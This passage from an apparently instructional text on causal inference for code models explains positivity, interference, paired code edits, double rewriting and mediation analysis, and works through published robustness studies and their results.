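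Some treatment labels are so vague that an estimated effect is hard to interpret. VanderWeele and Hernán divided 229 older adults by whether they scored above 35 on a loneliness scale. After adjustment, the lonelier group scored 2.44 points higher on a scale of depressive symptoms. In principle, this difference could be the effect of randomly assigning people to levels of loneliness, but nobody could run that experiment. It is also hard to tell whether a study has adjusted for the causes of the underlying treatment without knowing what that treatment is. A label like "low-quality code" has the same problems, so a researcher would do better to study specific properties, such as vague names or duplicated lines.

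### Positivity

Positivity means that

p(T = t | Z = z) > 0

for both values of t and every z that occurs in the population. It applies only to the variables that exchangeability requires. If there is no need to adjust for the day of the week, it doesn't matter whether bugs appear on every day.

Positivity fails if the rest of the code determines the treatment. For example, a researcher might ask whether declaring the types of a function's parameters lowers the model's loss on the function's body. If language is a confounder, the researcher has to compare functions with and without these declarations within each language. Python allows this comparison because the declarations are optional, but Java doesn't because it requires them for every method.

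Suppose half the functions are in Java and half in Python, and half of the Python functions declare their types.

| Functions | Share of corpus | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Java, with types | 50% | 0.80 |
| Python, with types | 25% | 0.90 |
| Python, without types | 25% | 1.00 |

In Python, declaring types lowers the loss by 0.10. The propensity-score formula for the whole corpus gives

- with types: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.85
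- without types: 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50

so types appear to raise the loss by 0.35. The second mean is too low because Java contributes nothing to it, as if its loss were zero. Dividing by the total weight, as many programs do, changes the second mean to 1.00 and the effect to −0.15. This has the right sign, but it compares a mix of Java and Python with Python alone. A regression would also give an answer, by assuming that types have the same effect in Java as in Python. The safer choice is to limit the estimand to Python.

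Positivity is easier to test than exchangeability because researchers can count the units in each combination of treatment and confounders. These counts become small when there are many confounders. Palacio and colleagues list 16 candidate confounders, including lines of code, complexity and the numbers of loops, string literals and lambda expressions. Splitting each into "low" and "high" gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, more than the 64,722 Java methods in their bug dataset. The problem is less severe than this suggests, because the measurements are correlated and the dataset pairs buggy methods with their fixes. Still, adding variables to make exchangeability more plausible usually makes positivity less plausible.

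### When the text determines the treatment

Adjusting for the whole text, perhaps through a neural network that summarizes it, does not solve confounding because positivity fails for every snippet. The text seems to contain everything that could affect the model's score, but it also includes the bug if there is one, so the probability of the bug given the full text is either 0 or 1.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study this problem in ordinary writing. One of their questions is whether a polite complaint gets a faster response. The topic of the complaint may affect both its politeness and the response time, so they need to adjust for the topic without adjusting for the politeness itself. They divide the text into three parts:

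- X_A depends only on the treatment, such as a polite phrase that would fit any complaint.
- X_Z depends only on other properties, such as the topic.
- X_AZ depends on both, such as a polite phrase specific to the topic.

They discard X_A and adjust for the rest. The same topic can then appear in both polite and rude complaints, which may restore positivity (they call it overlap). Their estimand is a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of the treatment with some of its consequences held fixed:

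E[ E(Y | X_AZ, X_Z, do(T = 1)) − E(Y | X_AZ, X_Z, do(T = 0)) ]

The outer average is over texts that had the treatment. Gui and Veitch prove that observational data identify this effect if three conditions hold. The causal graph must be correct, readers must perceive the treatment the writer intended, and both treatment values must be possible given X_AZ and X_Z. If people never complain politely about some topic, the third condition, overlap, fails, and their method doesn't fix this.

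Nobody has to label the three parts by hand. A language model learns to make two predictions of each text's outcome, one with the treatment and one without. These predictions contain much less information than the full text, but enough for the adjustment. A second model uses them to estimate the probability of treatment, and a standard estimator combines the results.

Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true effect. The treatment was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars. The simpler method, which uses only the outcome predictions, gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect at most 2% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it between 57% and 87% of the time, depending on the simulation, which is still short of 95%. On real complaints to a US financial regulator, politeness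 appeared to lower the chance of a response within 15 days by 3.8 percentage points before adjustment and to raise it by 20 points after it.

Applying the method to code models raises two difficulties. First, if the treatment is adding a comment, the words that describe a particular function belong to X_AZ. The controlled direct effect holds these words fixed, so it excludes the effect of the information in the comment, which may be the main reason comments help. Second, the method assumes that X_A affects the outcome only by indicating the treatment. This may be reasonable for a person who notices that an email is polite, but a code model responds to individual tokens. Two bugs both labelled "buggy" could affect its predictions differently, which is again the problem of treatment versions.

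### No interference

With N snippets, no interference means that

Yᵢ(t₁, …, t_N) = Yᵢ(tᵢ)

so only the snippet's own treatment matters. Without this assumption, 20 snippets with a two-valued treatment could give each snippet 2²⁰ potential outcomes, over a million, instead of two. Stith and colleagues combine no interference with the absence of hidden treatment versions in the "stable unit treatment value assumption".

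The assumption holds when a researcher sends each snippet to a frozen model as a separate query with nothing carried over from earlier ones. It can fail when several snippets share a prompt. Suppose an assistant receives two functions together and writes a new function to extend each. When neither original has a bug, 20% of the new functions fail. A bug in one original raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points for the new function that extends it and by 6 points for the other new function.

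| Functions with a bug | Failure rate, buggy function | Failure rate, bug-free function |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 20% |
| One, chosen at random | 30% | 26% |
| Both | 36% | – |

If the researcher puts a bug into one function of each pair, the failure rates of the buggy and bug-free functions differ by 4 points. Putting bugs into both functions raises the failure rate by 16 points. The comparison within pairs is misleading, even with randomization, because the bug-free functions are also affected by the other function's bug. The researcher can fix this by using the whole prompt as the unit and assigning the treatment to all of it, or by defining the effect on the neighbouring function as a separate estimand. A developer whose assistant works with many files at once might be more interested in that effect.

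An agent with memory can cause interference between tasks. If it finds a reversed operator in one task and saves a note to check operators, it may do better on later tasks, including those without bugs. Running the same agent on both versions of a task is especially risky, because the agent may remember its earlier solution. Hernán and Robins call the equivalent problem in medicine a carryover effect. Clearing the memory before each run prevents this interference.

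Treatments in the training data almost always cause interference. If a researcher adds comments to half the files in a training set, the trained model's loss on the uncommented files also depends on those comments, because all the files affect the same weights. To estimate the effect of commented training data, the researcher therefore has to treat the whole training set as the unit.

### Keeping the model the same

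The potential outcomes also depend on the model's weights. If a company updates a hosted model without changing its name, Y(0) and Y(1) can both change, and so can the ATE.

Suppose the old release of the model passes the tests for 50% of clean tasks and 40% of buggy ones, and the new release passes 60% and 52%. The bug lowers the pass rate by 10 points for the old release and 8 for the new one. A researcher who runs the clean tasks on the old release and the buggy ones on the new release will compare 50% with 52% and conclude that the bug raises the pass rate by 2 points.

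Randomizing the order solves part of the problem. If half of the tasks run clean first and the other half buggy first, with the update in between, the differences are +2 and −20 points, which average −9. Hernán and Robins show that, without carryover, a randomized crossover experiment like this estimates the average of the effects in the two periods, but −9 points is not the effect for either release.

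It is better to run both versions of each task close together, record the release and the date, and repeat a few fixed queries throughout the study to detect changes. Changes to the hidden instructions that a company adds to each query can have the same effect as new weights. Using downloaded weights avoids the problem. Palacio and colleagues trained all but one of their models themselves and used a public release for the other, so updates could not affect their comparisons. An effect found in one release may not hold in the next, and Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which a finding should transfer.

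### The assumptions in found and edited code

The table assumes that the model itself doesn't change during the study.

| Assumption | Found corpora | Researcher-edited code |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | Requires measuring and adjusting for every confounder, which the data can't confirm | Holds by design if a coin toss decides which snippets to edit, or if every snippet appears in both versions |
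| Consistency | "Buggy" covers whatever mix of bugs programmers wrote, and the effect applies to that mix | The editing rule sets the mix, which may not resemble real bugs, and edits may have side effects |
| Positivity | Fails where the rest of the code fixes the treatment, or if the researcher adjusts for the full text | Holds for snippets that the rule can edit, and the estimand covers only those |
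| No interference | Holds for separate queries to a frozen model, but can fail if snippets share a prompt | The same, and an agent that works on both versions of a task must not keep its memory |

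## Editing the code and querying the model again

A researcher can run a frozen code model on both versions of a snippet and observe both Y(0) and Y(1), whereas a doctor sees each patient either with a drug or without it. Comparing the two outcomes removes confounding by the snippet's attributes, but almost every edit also changes something besides the property of interest.

### The estimand for paired edits

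Let xᵢ(0) and xᵢ(1) be the two versions of snippet i, and let m be the procedure that runs the frozen model on a text and scores the result. The within-pair difference is

Dᵢ = m(xᵢ(1)) − m(xᵢ(0)) = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

If the n snippets are a random sample from some population, then

E[(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = ATE

The derivation doesn't assume exchangeability, because no potential outcome is missing.

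The adjustment formula leads to the same conclusion. Let Z be any attribute that the snippet had before the edit, such as its original length or its author's experience. Every snippet appears once under each treatment, so p(z | t) = p(z), and

Σ_z p(y | t, z) p(z) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) p(z | t) = p(y | t)

Adjusting for Z therefore changes nothing, even if Z strongly affects the outcome. This also holds for attributes that nobody recorded.

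Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.4 across snippets, and the losses on the two versions of a snippet have a correlation of 0.95. The standard error of the mean difference is then 0.006 with 400 pairs, compared with 0.028 for 400 buggy snippets and 400 unrelated clean ones.

When the outcome depends on sampled completions, counting how often the result changes is misleading. A model that passes a task half the time will give different results on half of all pairs of runs, even if nobody edits the code.

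Paired edits estimate the effect only for the population of code that was sampled. With the earlier effects of 0.3 on complex code and 0.1 on simple code, the ATE is 0.14 in a benchmark where 20% of the snippets are complex, and 0.24 in a repository where 70% are. A researcher could reweight the benchmark to match the repository, but this assumes that complexity is the only relevant difference between them and requires the benchmark to contain every kind of code in the repository.

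### Early tests of programming concepts

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, applied paired edits to ten models of the time. They edited correct Python solutions without changing what the programs did, and ran the tests to confirm this. They then cut both versions at the same place and had the models complete them. These are the average "mutation effects" for StarCoder, an open code model:

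| Edit | HumanEval and MBPP exercises | CodeContests problems |
|---|---|---|
| Replace variable names with random strings | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Shuffle names among variables | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| Negate an if-condition and swap its branches | 21.1% | 30.9% |
| Swap two independent statements | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Rename a variable from its second definition onwards | 5.0% | 22.9% |

The last row may show how much an effect can depend on the population, although the 5.0% comes from only 22 pairs.

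A mutation effect differs from an ATE because it counts any change between passing and failing, in either direction, and leaves out problems that the model fails in both versions. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a model solves 40 in both versions, 12 only in the original, 6 only after the edit and 42 in neither. The ATE is −6 percentage points, but the mutation effect is 18/58, or 31%.

The published results also cover only problems on which the model had some success with the original version. If completions vary, this selection inflates accuracy on the original. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt on either version has a 65% chance of solving the original at least once in ten attempts. Among the problems that qualify, its average accuracy is about 15% on the original and 10% on the edited version, so the edit appears to reduce accuracy even though it has no effect.

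StarCoder's errors also depended on the direction of the edit. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered its accuracy by 16.9 points, while the reverse edit lowered it by 1.5. In its training data, `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. A poor grasp of control flow would not by itself explain this asymmetry, so part of the measured effect probably came from the new operator being rarer.

### The edit and the property

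Let S stand for the incidental features of a text, such as its length, its tokenisation and how common its wording is. Suppose an edit changes the treatment from 0 to 1 and also changes S from s to s′. The effect of the edit as performed is

E[Y(1, s′) − Y(0, s)]

The effect of the property alone is

E[Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)]

A paired edit identifies the effect of the edit as performed. This differs from the effect of the property alone by E[Y(1, s′) − Y(1, s)], the effect of the incidental changes from s to s′. A company deciding whether to strip comments before sending code to a model needs the effect of the edit as performed, while a researcher testing whether a model relies on the meaning of names needs the effect of the property alone.

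Sometimes an edit cannot change one property of the code alone. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) examined 23 code metrics, such as the number of local variables, and noted that changing one also changes others. It therefore used real commits as edits and measured how well changes in the metrics explained changes in a model's predictions. The metric changes explained 42% of the variance for UniXcoder, a small model, but almost none for two larger models. Comparing a function with its own earlier version removes confounding by attributes that stay the same. But a commit can fix a vulnerability while changing the metrics, so the 42% is not necessarily an effect of the metrics themselves.

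Automatic edits are more targeted, but they have side effects too.

| Edit | How software makes it | What it keeps fixed | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Finds every use of a variable and replaces the name | Compilation and test results, unless the program looks up names as it runs | Tokenisation, rarity of the text, hints about purpose |
| Removing comments | Deletes the parts that a parser marks as comments | Compilation and test results, unless a tool or the program itself reads the comments | Length, position of later code, information about purpose |
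| Inserting dead code | Adds code that has no effect on the result | Compilation and test results | Length, distance between related lines, repetition |
| Injecting a bug | Reverses an operator or has a language model rewrite an expression | Valid syntax; at least one test result must change | Rarity of the text, agreement with names and comments |

### Renaming

The side effects of renaming a variable depend largely on the new name. The tools in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) replace a program's most frequently used variable name with a random string of letters and digits, a name suggested by a language model, or `VAR_0`. If `total` is one token and a random string is four, replacing eight uses adds 24 tokens. The random string is also rarer than `total` and removes the hint that the variable holds a sum.

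Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, compared versions of the same code with similar names, placeholders such as `var0`, and names from an unrelated snippet. They checked that the syntax trees were identical apart from the names. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Task | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Unrelated snippet's names |
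|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a description matches the code | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Choose between the correct description and the unrelated snippet's | 99.0% | – | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| Complete a function so that it passes its tests | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Infer the type of one variable | 82.6% | – | 79.5% | 84.9% |

In the second task, placeholders did no harm, but names from the other snippet lowered accuracy by 23 points. Both edits removed the original names, which suggests that the false hints caused the drop. In the last task, Shen and colleagues renamed only the variable in question and chose variables whose types were clear from the surrounding code. Neither edit changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The effect of renaming therefore depends on whether the task requires information that the names provide.

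In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave 14 newer models short Python functions and had them predict the output for a given input. To avoid rare names, they drew replacement names from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common ones more often. A second set of edits included adding dead code, swapping operands and converting between `for` and `while` loops. They ran these edited programs to check that the outputs stayed the same.

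| Model | Original | Renamed | Other edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

Spiess and colleagues used McNemar's test, which suits paired results because it depends only on the pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails. The drops were statistically significant except for Gemini 3 Pro on renamed code.

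GPT-5.2's large fall may have little to do with names. Its accuracy also fell, from 99.1% to 76.2%, when Spiess and colleagues kept the programs and inputs the same but added instructions about types and exceptions to the prompt. Accuracy rose slightly for the other two models in the table. Perhaps GPT-5.2's training data included the benchmark in its usual form, so that almost any change to the prompt made the answers harder to retrieve. If so, the prompt's familiarity to the model is another incidental feature that an edit can change, even if the new names are common.

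### Comments

According to *Inside Out* (2025), some earlier studies found that removing comments had little effect, while others found that it improved results. Incorrect comments can do much more harm than missing ones. The treatment "has a comment" therefore includes versions with opposite effects.

The source of the comments matters as well. Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, found that comments could as much as triple the share of bugs that models fixed. Fewer than 20% of their Java methods originally had comments, so they had a language model write new ones from the fixed version of each method. These comments were meant to simulate those of developers who document their code properly, but they can also reveal the fix. For example, if a method fails to notify nearby devices of a change, the model can infer what to add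 from a comment stating that the method notifies them. The largest gain also required comments in the training data, so it combines the effects of comments in training and in the input.

In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of correct content. They took comments that a strong model had written while solving programming problems and placed them at the start of a weaker model's answer. They also had a language model introduce one mistake into each block of comments, such as the name of the wrong algorithm, without changing the length or tone. The table shows the share of problems solved with comments from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, limited to problems that Gemini had solved itself.

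| Weaker model | No added comments | Correct comments | Comments with one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |

The last two columns differ by 11 to 24 points. This difference estimates the effect of correctness better than a comparison with uncommented code, because both versions contain comments of similar length and style. Across all pairs of models, correct comments raised the success rate by 17.2 points on average, while comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8.

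Pan and colleagues also used comments from problems that the strong model had failed to solve. These comments had almost no effect, but the weaker models already solved very few of those problems, so their success rate had little room to fall.

### Dead code and bugs

The dead-code tool in *Beyond Surface Alignment* adds a dummy loop or condition at a random location and fills it with a copy of nearby statements, so the edit adds repetition as well as length. Shen and colleagues found that dead code lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy at matching code with descriptions from 78.3% to 64.0%, but lowered three other models' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

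Reversing an operator, as Dinh and colleagues did, often produces unusual code, so *Coding in a Bubble?* used a method that tends to produce more plausible bugs. The researchers removed part of a program and had a language model fill the gap without seeing the surrounding project. They kept the result if it differed from the original code and failed the project's tests, which gave 3,683 bugs. They then had four models adapt the buggy code to the project. The best model, Kimi-K2, passed the tests in 55.9% of cases. The bugs lowered the models' performance by up to 30%, and the models often copied the bugs into their answers.

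In one example, a program needs to combine two status flags with a bitwise OR, but the code uses `+`. GPT-4o kept the `+` with a probability of about 100%. When the researchers replaced it with a blank or with `-`, which is also wrong, the model wrote the correct operator. The effect of a wrong operator depended on whether it looked plausible, and the method's name, `add`, made `+` look right.

### Matched controls and varied edits

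Researchers can remove an edit's side effects by subtracting the effect of a control edit, which should reproduce those side effects without changing the target property. Suppose the target edit changes the mean outcome by τ + s, where τ is the effect of the property and s is the side effect. If the control edit changes the mean outcome by c, the difference between the two changes is τ + s − c. This equals τ only if c = s, which the researcher has to justify.

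Shen and colleagues used such a control when they renamed functions defined outside a snippet. To keep the program working, they had to add lines linking each new name to the original function. GPT-3.5's matching accuracy fell by 17.8 points, from 71.5% with only local names replaced to 53.7%. Adding dead code of a similar structure, without renaming the outside functions, lowered it to 56.2%, which leaves only about 2.5 points of the fall to attribute to the renaming. This estimate is approximate because a link to a real function isn't the same as dead code, and the original name still appeared once in the added lines.

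*Compared to What?* applied the idea to medical questions. Changing a patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, not significantly different from the 14.1% for paraphrasing one sentence. For their main analyses, the researchers had a language model paraphrase each prompt while changing roughly the same share of tokens as the target edit.

The property may still have an effect when the rates of change are similar, because the changes may differ in direction. For example, an edit might change 70 of 1,000 answers from "no" to "yes", while a paraphrase changes 35 in each direction. Both change 7% of the answers, but only the edit raises the share of "yes" answers. *Compared to What?* therefore also uses regression to measure direction, which revealed a clear gender bias when models predicted people's occupations from biographies.

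A researcher can also change the same property with several different edits. For example, three separate edits could make names vague by replacing them with placeholders, abbreviations or generic words. If all three have a similar effect, a side effect of just one of them is unlikely to be the explanation. The edits might still share a side effect that explains the result, such as making a benchmark less familiar to the model.

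### Rewriting twice

Some properties, such as the clarity of an explanation, are too complex for a simple editing tool to change. A language model can rewrite the text, but it may also correct spelling or change the layout. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with these unintended changes by rewriting each text twice. The method estimates how an attribute of a written answer affects the score that a reward model gives it.

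If the original has the attribute (T = 1), the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. If the original lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. In both cases, the researcher compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. Averaging the differences over the originals with the attribute gives the effect on the treated, and averaging over all the originals gives the ATE.

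To see why the errors can cancel, suppose the outcome is

Y = g(T, Z) + h(S)

where Z contains features that the rewriter leaves alone and S contains those it may change. Let S′ and S″ be the incidental features after the first and second rewrites. For an original with the attribute, the two comparisons are

```
original − first rewrite:        g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(S) − h(S′)
second rewrite − first rewrite:  g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(S″) − h(S′)
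```

If S′ and S″ have the same distribution, the last two terms in the second line cancel on average. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is then unbiased. The proof assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score is the same whatever the values of T and Z.

The researchers tested double rewriting on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the first word and corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the initial vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the expected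 effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more mistakes, while the single-rewrite estimate became more biased.

These experiments used prose, and both assumptions could fail for code. A model may repair other mistakes when it removes a bug but not when it inserts one, so the side effects would depend on the direction of the edit. When restoring comments, the rewriter can't recover facts that appeared only in the deleted comments. The estimate would then apply to comments that a language model can infer from the code, which may be less useful than the originals. Simple tools are a better choice for renaming variables or deleting comments, since they make no unrequested changes.

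### Logs in which users chose the model

Rerunning a model produces new outputs but doesn't show how users would have rated them. Suppose a company wants to compare two coding assistants using logged ratings from users who chose their own assistant. Half the users are beginners, who give high ratings, and half are experts, who give low ones. Eighty percent of experts choose assistant A, and 80% of beginners choose assistant B.

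| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patches that are tidy | 80% | 60% |
| Mean rating from beginners | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Mean rating from experts | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Mean rating in the logs | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Mean rating if everyone used it | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Both groups rate A higher, but B looks better in the logs because more of its users are beginners.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how a small experiment and a simulator can identify the correct values. In the experiment, the company assigns assistants at random and collects ratings. This gives r(x, m), the average rating of output m for request x. The simulator then runs each assistant on the same kinds of request. The value of assistant a is

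μ(a) = E_X[ E_M[ r(X, M) ] ]

where the inner average is over the outputs M that assistant a generates for request X.

In the example, suppose the experiment gives an average rating of 0.7 for tidy patches and 0.5 for untidy ones. The value of A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, and the value of B is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. The logs can't replace the experiment even for these ratings. Most experts in the logs use A, so they receive more of the tidy patches, and the average rating of a tidy patch in the logs is 0.68 instead of 0.7.

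The result depends on several assumptions:

- The choice of assistant affects the rating only through the output.
- Given the request and the assistant, the user's unrecorded traits don't affect the output.
- The simulator generates the same distribution of outputs as the real assistant, and the experiment covers those outputs.
- Users rate a given output in the same way in the experiment and in normal use.
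- The requests in the experiment represent those in the target population.

The second assumption is plausible for a single request but usually fails in a longer conversation, where an expert's follow-up questions can change the assistant's later answers.

The theorem holds without the logs, but they can reduce random error when the experiment is small. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this by choosing among models for news summaries. They used artificial logs so that they could control how users chose, and measured regret, the average loss from not choosing the best model for each article. With 20 randomised ratings, the best method that also used 2,000 log entries had a regret of 0.0128, against 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

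If the outcome is whether the code passes a fixed set of tests, the company doesn't need the experiment. It can score every simulated output directly, so users' traits have no effect on the score.

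## Separating effects of meaning from effects of surface form

If a model writes worse code after someone renames a function, the new name may be misleading about what the function should do, or it may simply be an unusual string. Causal mediation analysis tries to separate such explanations by dividing the effect of T on Y into a part that goes through a mediator, M, and a part that bypasses it. Here M would be the meaning of the code.

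### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let M(t) be the value of the mediator under treatment t, and let Y(t, m) be the outcome if a researcher sets the treatment to t and the mediator to m. If the researcher sets only the treatment, the mediator takes the value M(t), so the outcome is Y(t) = Y(t, M(t)).

| Effect | Definition | What happens to the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] | It responds to the treatment |
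| Controlled direct | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | It has the same value, m, for every unit |
| Natural direct | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | Each unit keeps the value it has under T = 0 |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | It changes as if T had changed, but T stays at 0 |

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The patient in the example takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if the researcher sets the aspirin to a normal dose.

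For a code example, suppose an assistant first writes a one-sentence summary of an unfinished function, then completes the function using both the summary and the original code. Let T = 1 if the function has a vague name and T = 0 if it has a clear one. M is whether the summary is correct, which happens for 90% of functions with clear names and 60% with vague ones. The pass rates are:

| | Correct summary | Wrong summary |
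|---|---|---|
| Clear name | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Vague name | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Combining each kind of name with each set of summaries gives four averages:

- clear names, summaries from clear names: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75
- vague names, summaries from vague names: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.46
- vague names, summaries from clear names: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.64
- clear names, summaries from vague names: 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60

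The total effect of a vague name is 0.46 − 0.75 = −0.29. The natural direct effect is 0.64 − 0.75 = −0.11, and the natural indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. These add up to −0.26 rather than −0.29, because a vague name does more harm when the summary is wrong. Measuring the indirect effect with the vague name in place, as E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] = 0.46 − 0.64 = −0.18, makes the sum exact.

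### The cross-world assumption

The natural direct effect depends on Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with a vague name and the summary that a clear name would have produced. No ordinary run of the assistant produces this combination. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, list four assumptions that together identify its mean from ordinary data, where X stands for measured attributes of the unit:

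- Consistency holds for the mediator as well as the outcome.
- Positivity holds for the treatment, and for the mediator under each treatment.
- Given X, no unmeasured confounder affects the treatment and the mediator, the treatment and the outcome, or the mediator and the outcome.
- Y(t, m) ⊥ M(t′) | X, even when t and t′ are different treatments.

The mean is then

E[Y(t, M(t′))] = Σ_x Σ_m E[Y | T = t, M = m, x] p(m | T = t′, x) p(x)

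The fourth assumption is called cross-world independence because it relates an outcome under one treatment to a mediator under another. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), it can't be enforced by randomization or falsified by data. Controlled direct effects don't require it, since they only involve setting two variables at once.

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe how the cross-world assumption could fail when the other three hold. They imagine a gene that slows people's walking if they don't have knee surgery and causes scarring if they do. Walking speed is the mediator and quality of life is the outcome. The gene links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, but it isn't an ordinary confounder because it never affects both under the same treatment. In their simulations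 with a binary outcome and realistic settings, the formula was wrong by up to 0.04. Without the cross-world assumption, the data in the worst of these cases were compatible with any natural direct effect from −0.424 to 0.566.

We can calculate the same bounds for the coding assistant. If we drop the cross-world assumption but keep the others, the natural direct effect of a vague name could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.05, so we wouldn't know whether this effect was harmful.

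Pearl notes that measuring natural effects directly would require testing the same people twice, which is rarely possible, but researchers can often test a frozen model twice. A researcher can run the assistant on a function with a clear name, save the summary, and then supply that summary together with the vague name. This measures Y(1, M(0)) directly, so the cross-world assumption is unnecessary. The method works only if the researcher can record the mediator and insert it into another run.

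Other researchers avoid the assumption by changing the estimand. Interventional effects replace each unit's own M(0) with a random draw from the distribution of M(0). In the example, each function would get a randomly drawn summary with a 90% chance of being correct. Separable effects divide the treatment into two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that affects it only in other ways. Nabi and Benkeser point out that this division has to make practical sense. It sometimes does for code, because a researcher can edit a program's wording and its behaviour separately.

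### CodeSCM

*CodeSCM* (Gupta, Bhatt and Jana, 2025) applies mediation analysis to prompts that ask a model to write a function. It divides each prompt into four parts and adds two latent (unobserved) mediators to the causal graph, one for the meaning of the code and one for the meaning of the natural language. The outcome is whether the generated function passes its tests.

Each part can be left unchanged, removed, or edited in a way intended to preserve its meaning.

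| Part of the prompt | Mediator it affects | How they removed it | Meaning-preserving edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Language | Deleted the description | Put `DOCSTRING:` before the description |
| Code structure, such as the function header | Code | Deleted the code and gave the function's name in the description | Inserted dead code under `if False:` |
| Function name | Both | Replaced it with a standard name such as `func` | Added `func_` in Python or `Method` in Java |
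| Input-output examples | Code | Deleted them | Replaced each `==` with two assertions, using `>=` and `<=` |

They define the total effect of a part as the accuracy with the original prompt minus the accuracy with the part removed. The direct effect is meant to capture paths that bypass both mediators, which they interpret as spurious correlations the model has learned. Their derivation has two steps:

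```
direct effect = E[Y(edited, M(original))] − E[Y(original)]
              = E[Y(edited)] − E[Y(original)]
```

The second line follows if the edit leaves the mediators unchanged, so that M(edited) = M(original). This step doesn't require cross-world independence, because the two worlds have the same mediator values. Gupta and colleagues report the result with the sign reversed, as a fall in accuracy.

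The study tested three models from 2023 and 2024. On HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval exercises with more tests, accuracy on the original prompts was 81.71% for GPT-4 Turbo, 53.05% for WizardCoder-15B and 55.49% for Llama-3-8B. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when part of the prompt was removed or edited.

| Part | GPT-4 Turbo: removed | Edited | WizardCoder: removed | Edited | Llama-3: removed | Edited |
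|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 42.08 | 1.22 | 30.49 | 5.49 | 33.54 | 3.66 |
| Code structure | 1.83 | 1.22 | 4.27 | 9.76 | 0.61 | 3.66 |
| Function name | 18.91 | 1.83 | 6.10 | 2.44 | 10.98 | 3.05 |
| Examples | 5.49 | 2.44 | 12.20 | 12.20 | 6.10 | 4.27 |

The two columns for a model measure different changes to the original prompt, a removal for the total effect and another change for the direct effect, so the direct effect is not a part of the total. Inserting dead code lowered WizardCoder's accuracy by more than twice as many points as removing the code structure did, so subtracting the direct effect from the total would give a negative "indirect effect" with no clear meaning. Decomposing the effect of removing the instructions would require the model's accuracy on a prompt that lacks them but keeps their meaning.

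Some of the direct effects are also very small. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks, so GPT-4 Turbo's loss of 2.44 points on edited examples is a net loss of four tasks. Even if the edit broke four tasks and fixed none, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125. On mMBPP+, a set of 399 short Python exercises, GPT-4 Turbo lost 6.26 points from the same edit, or about 25 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

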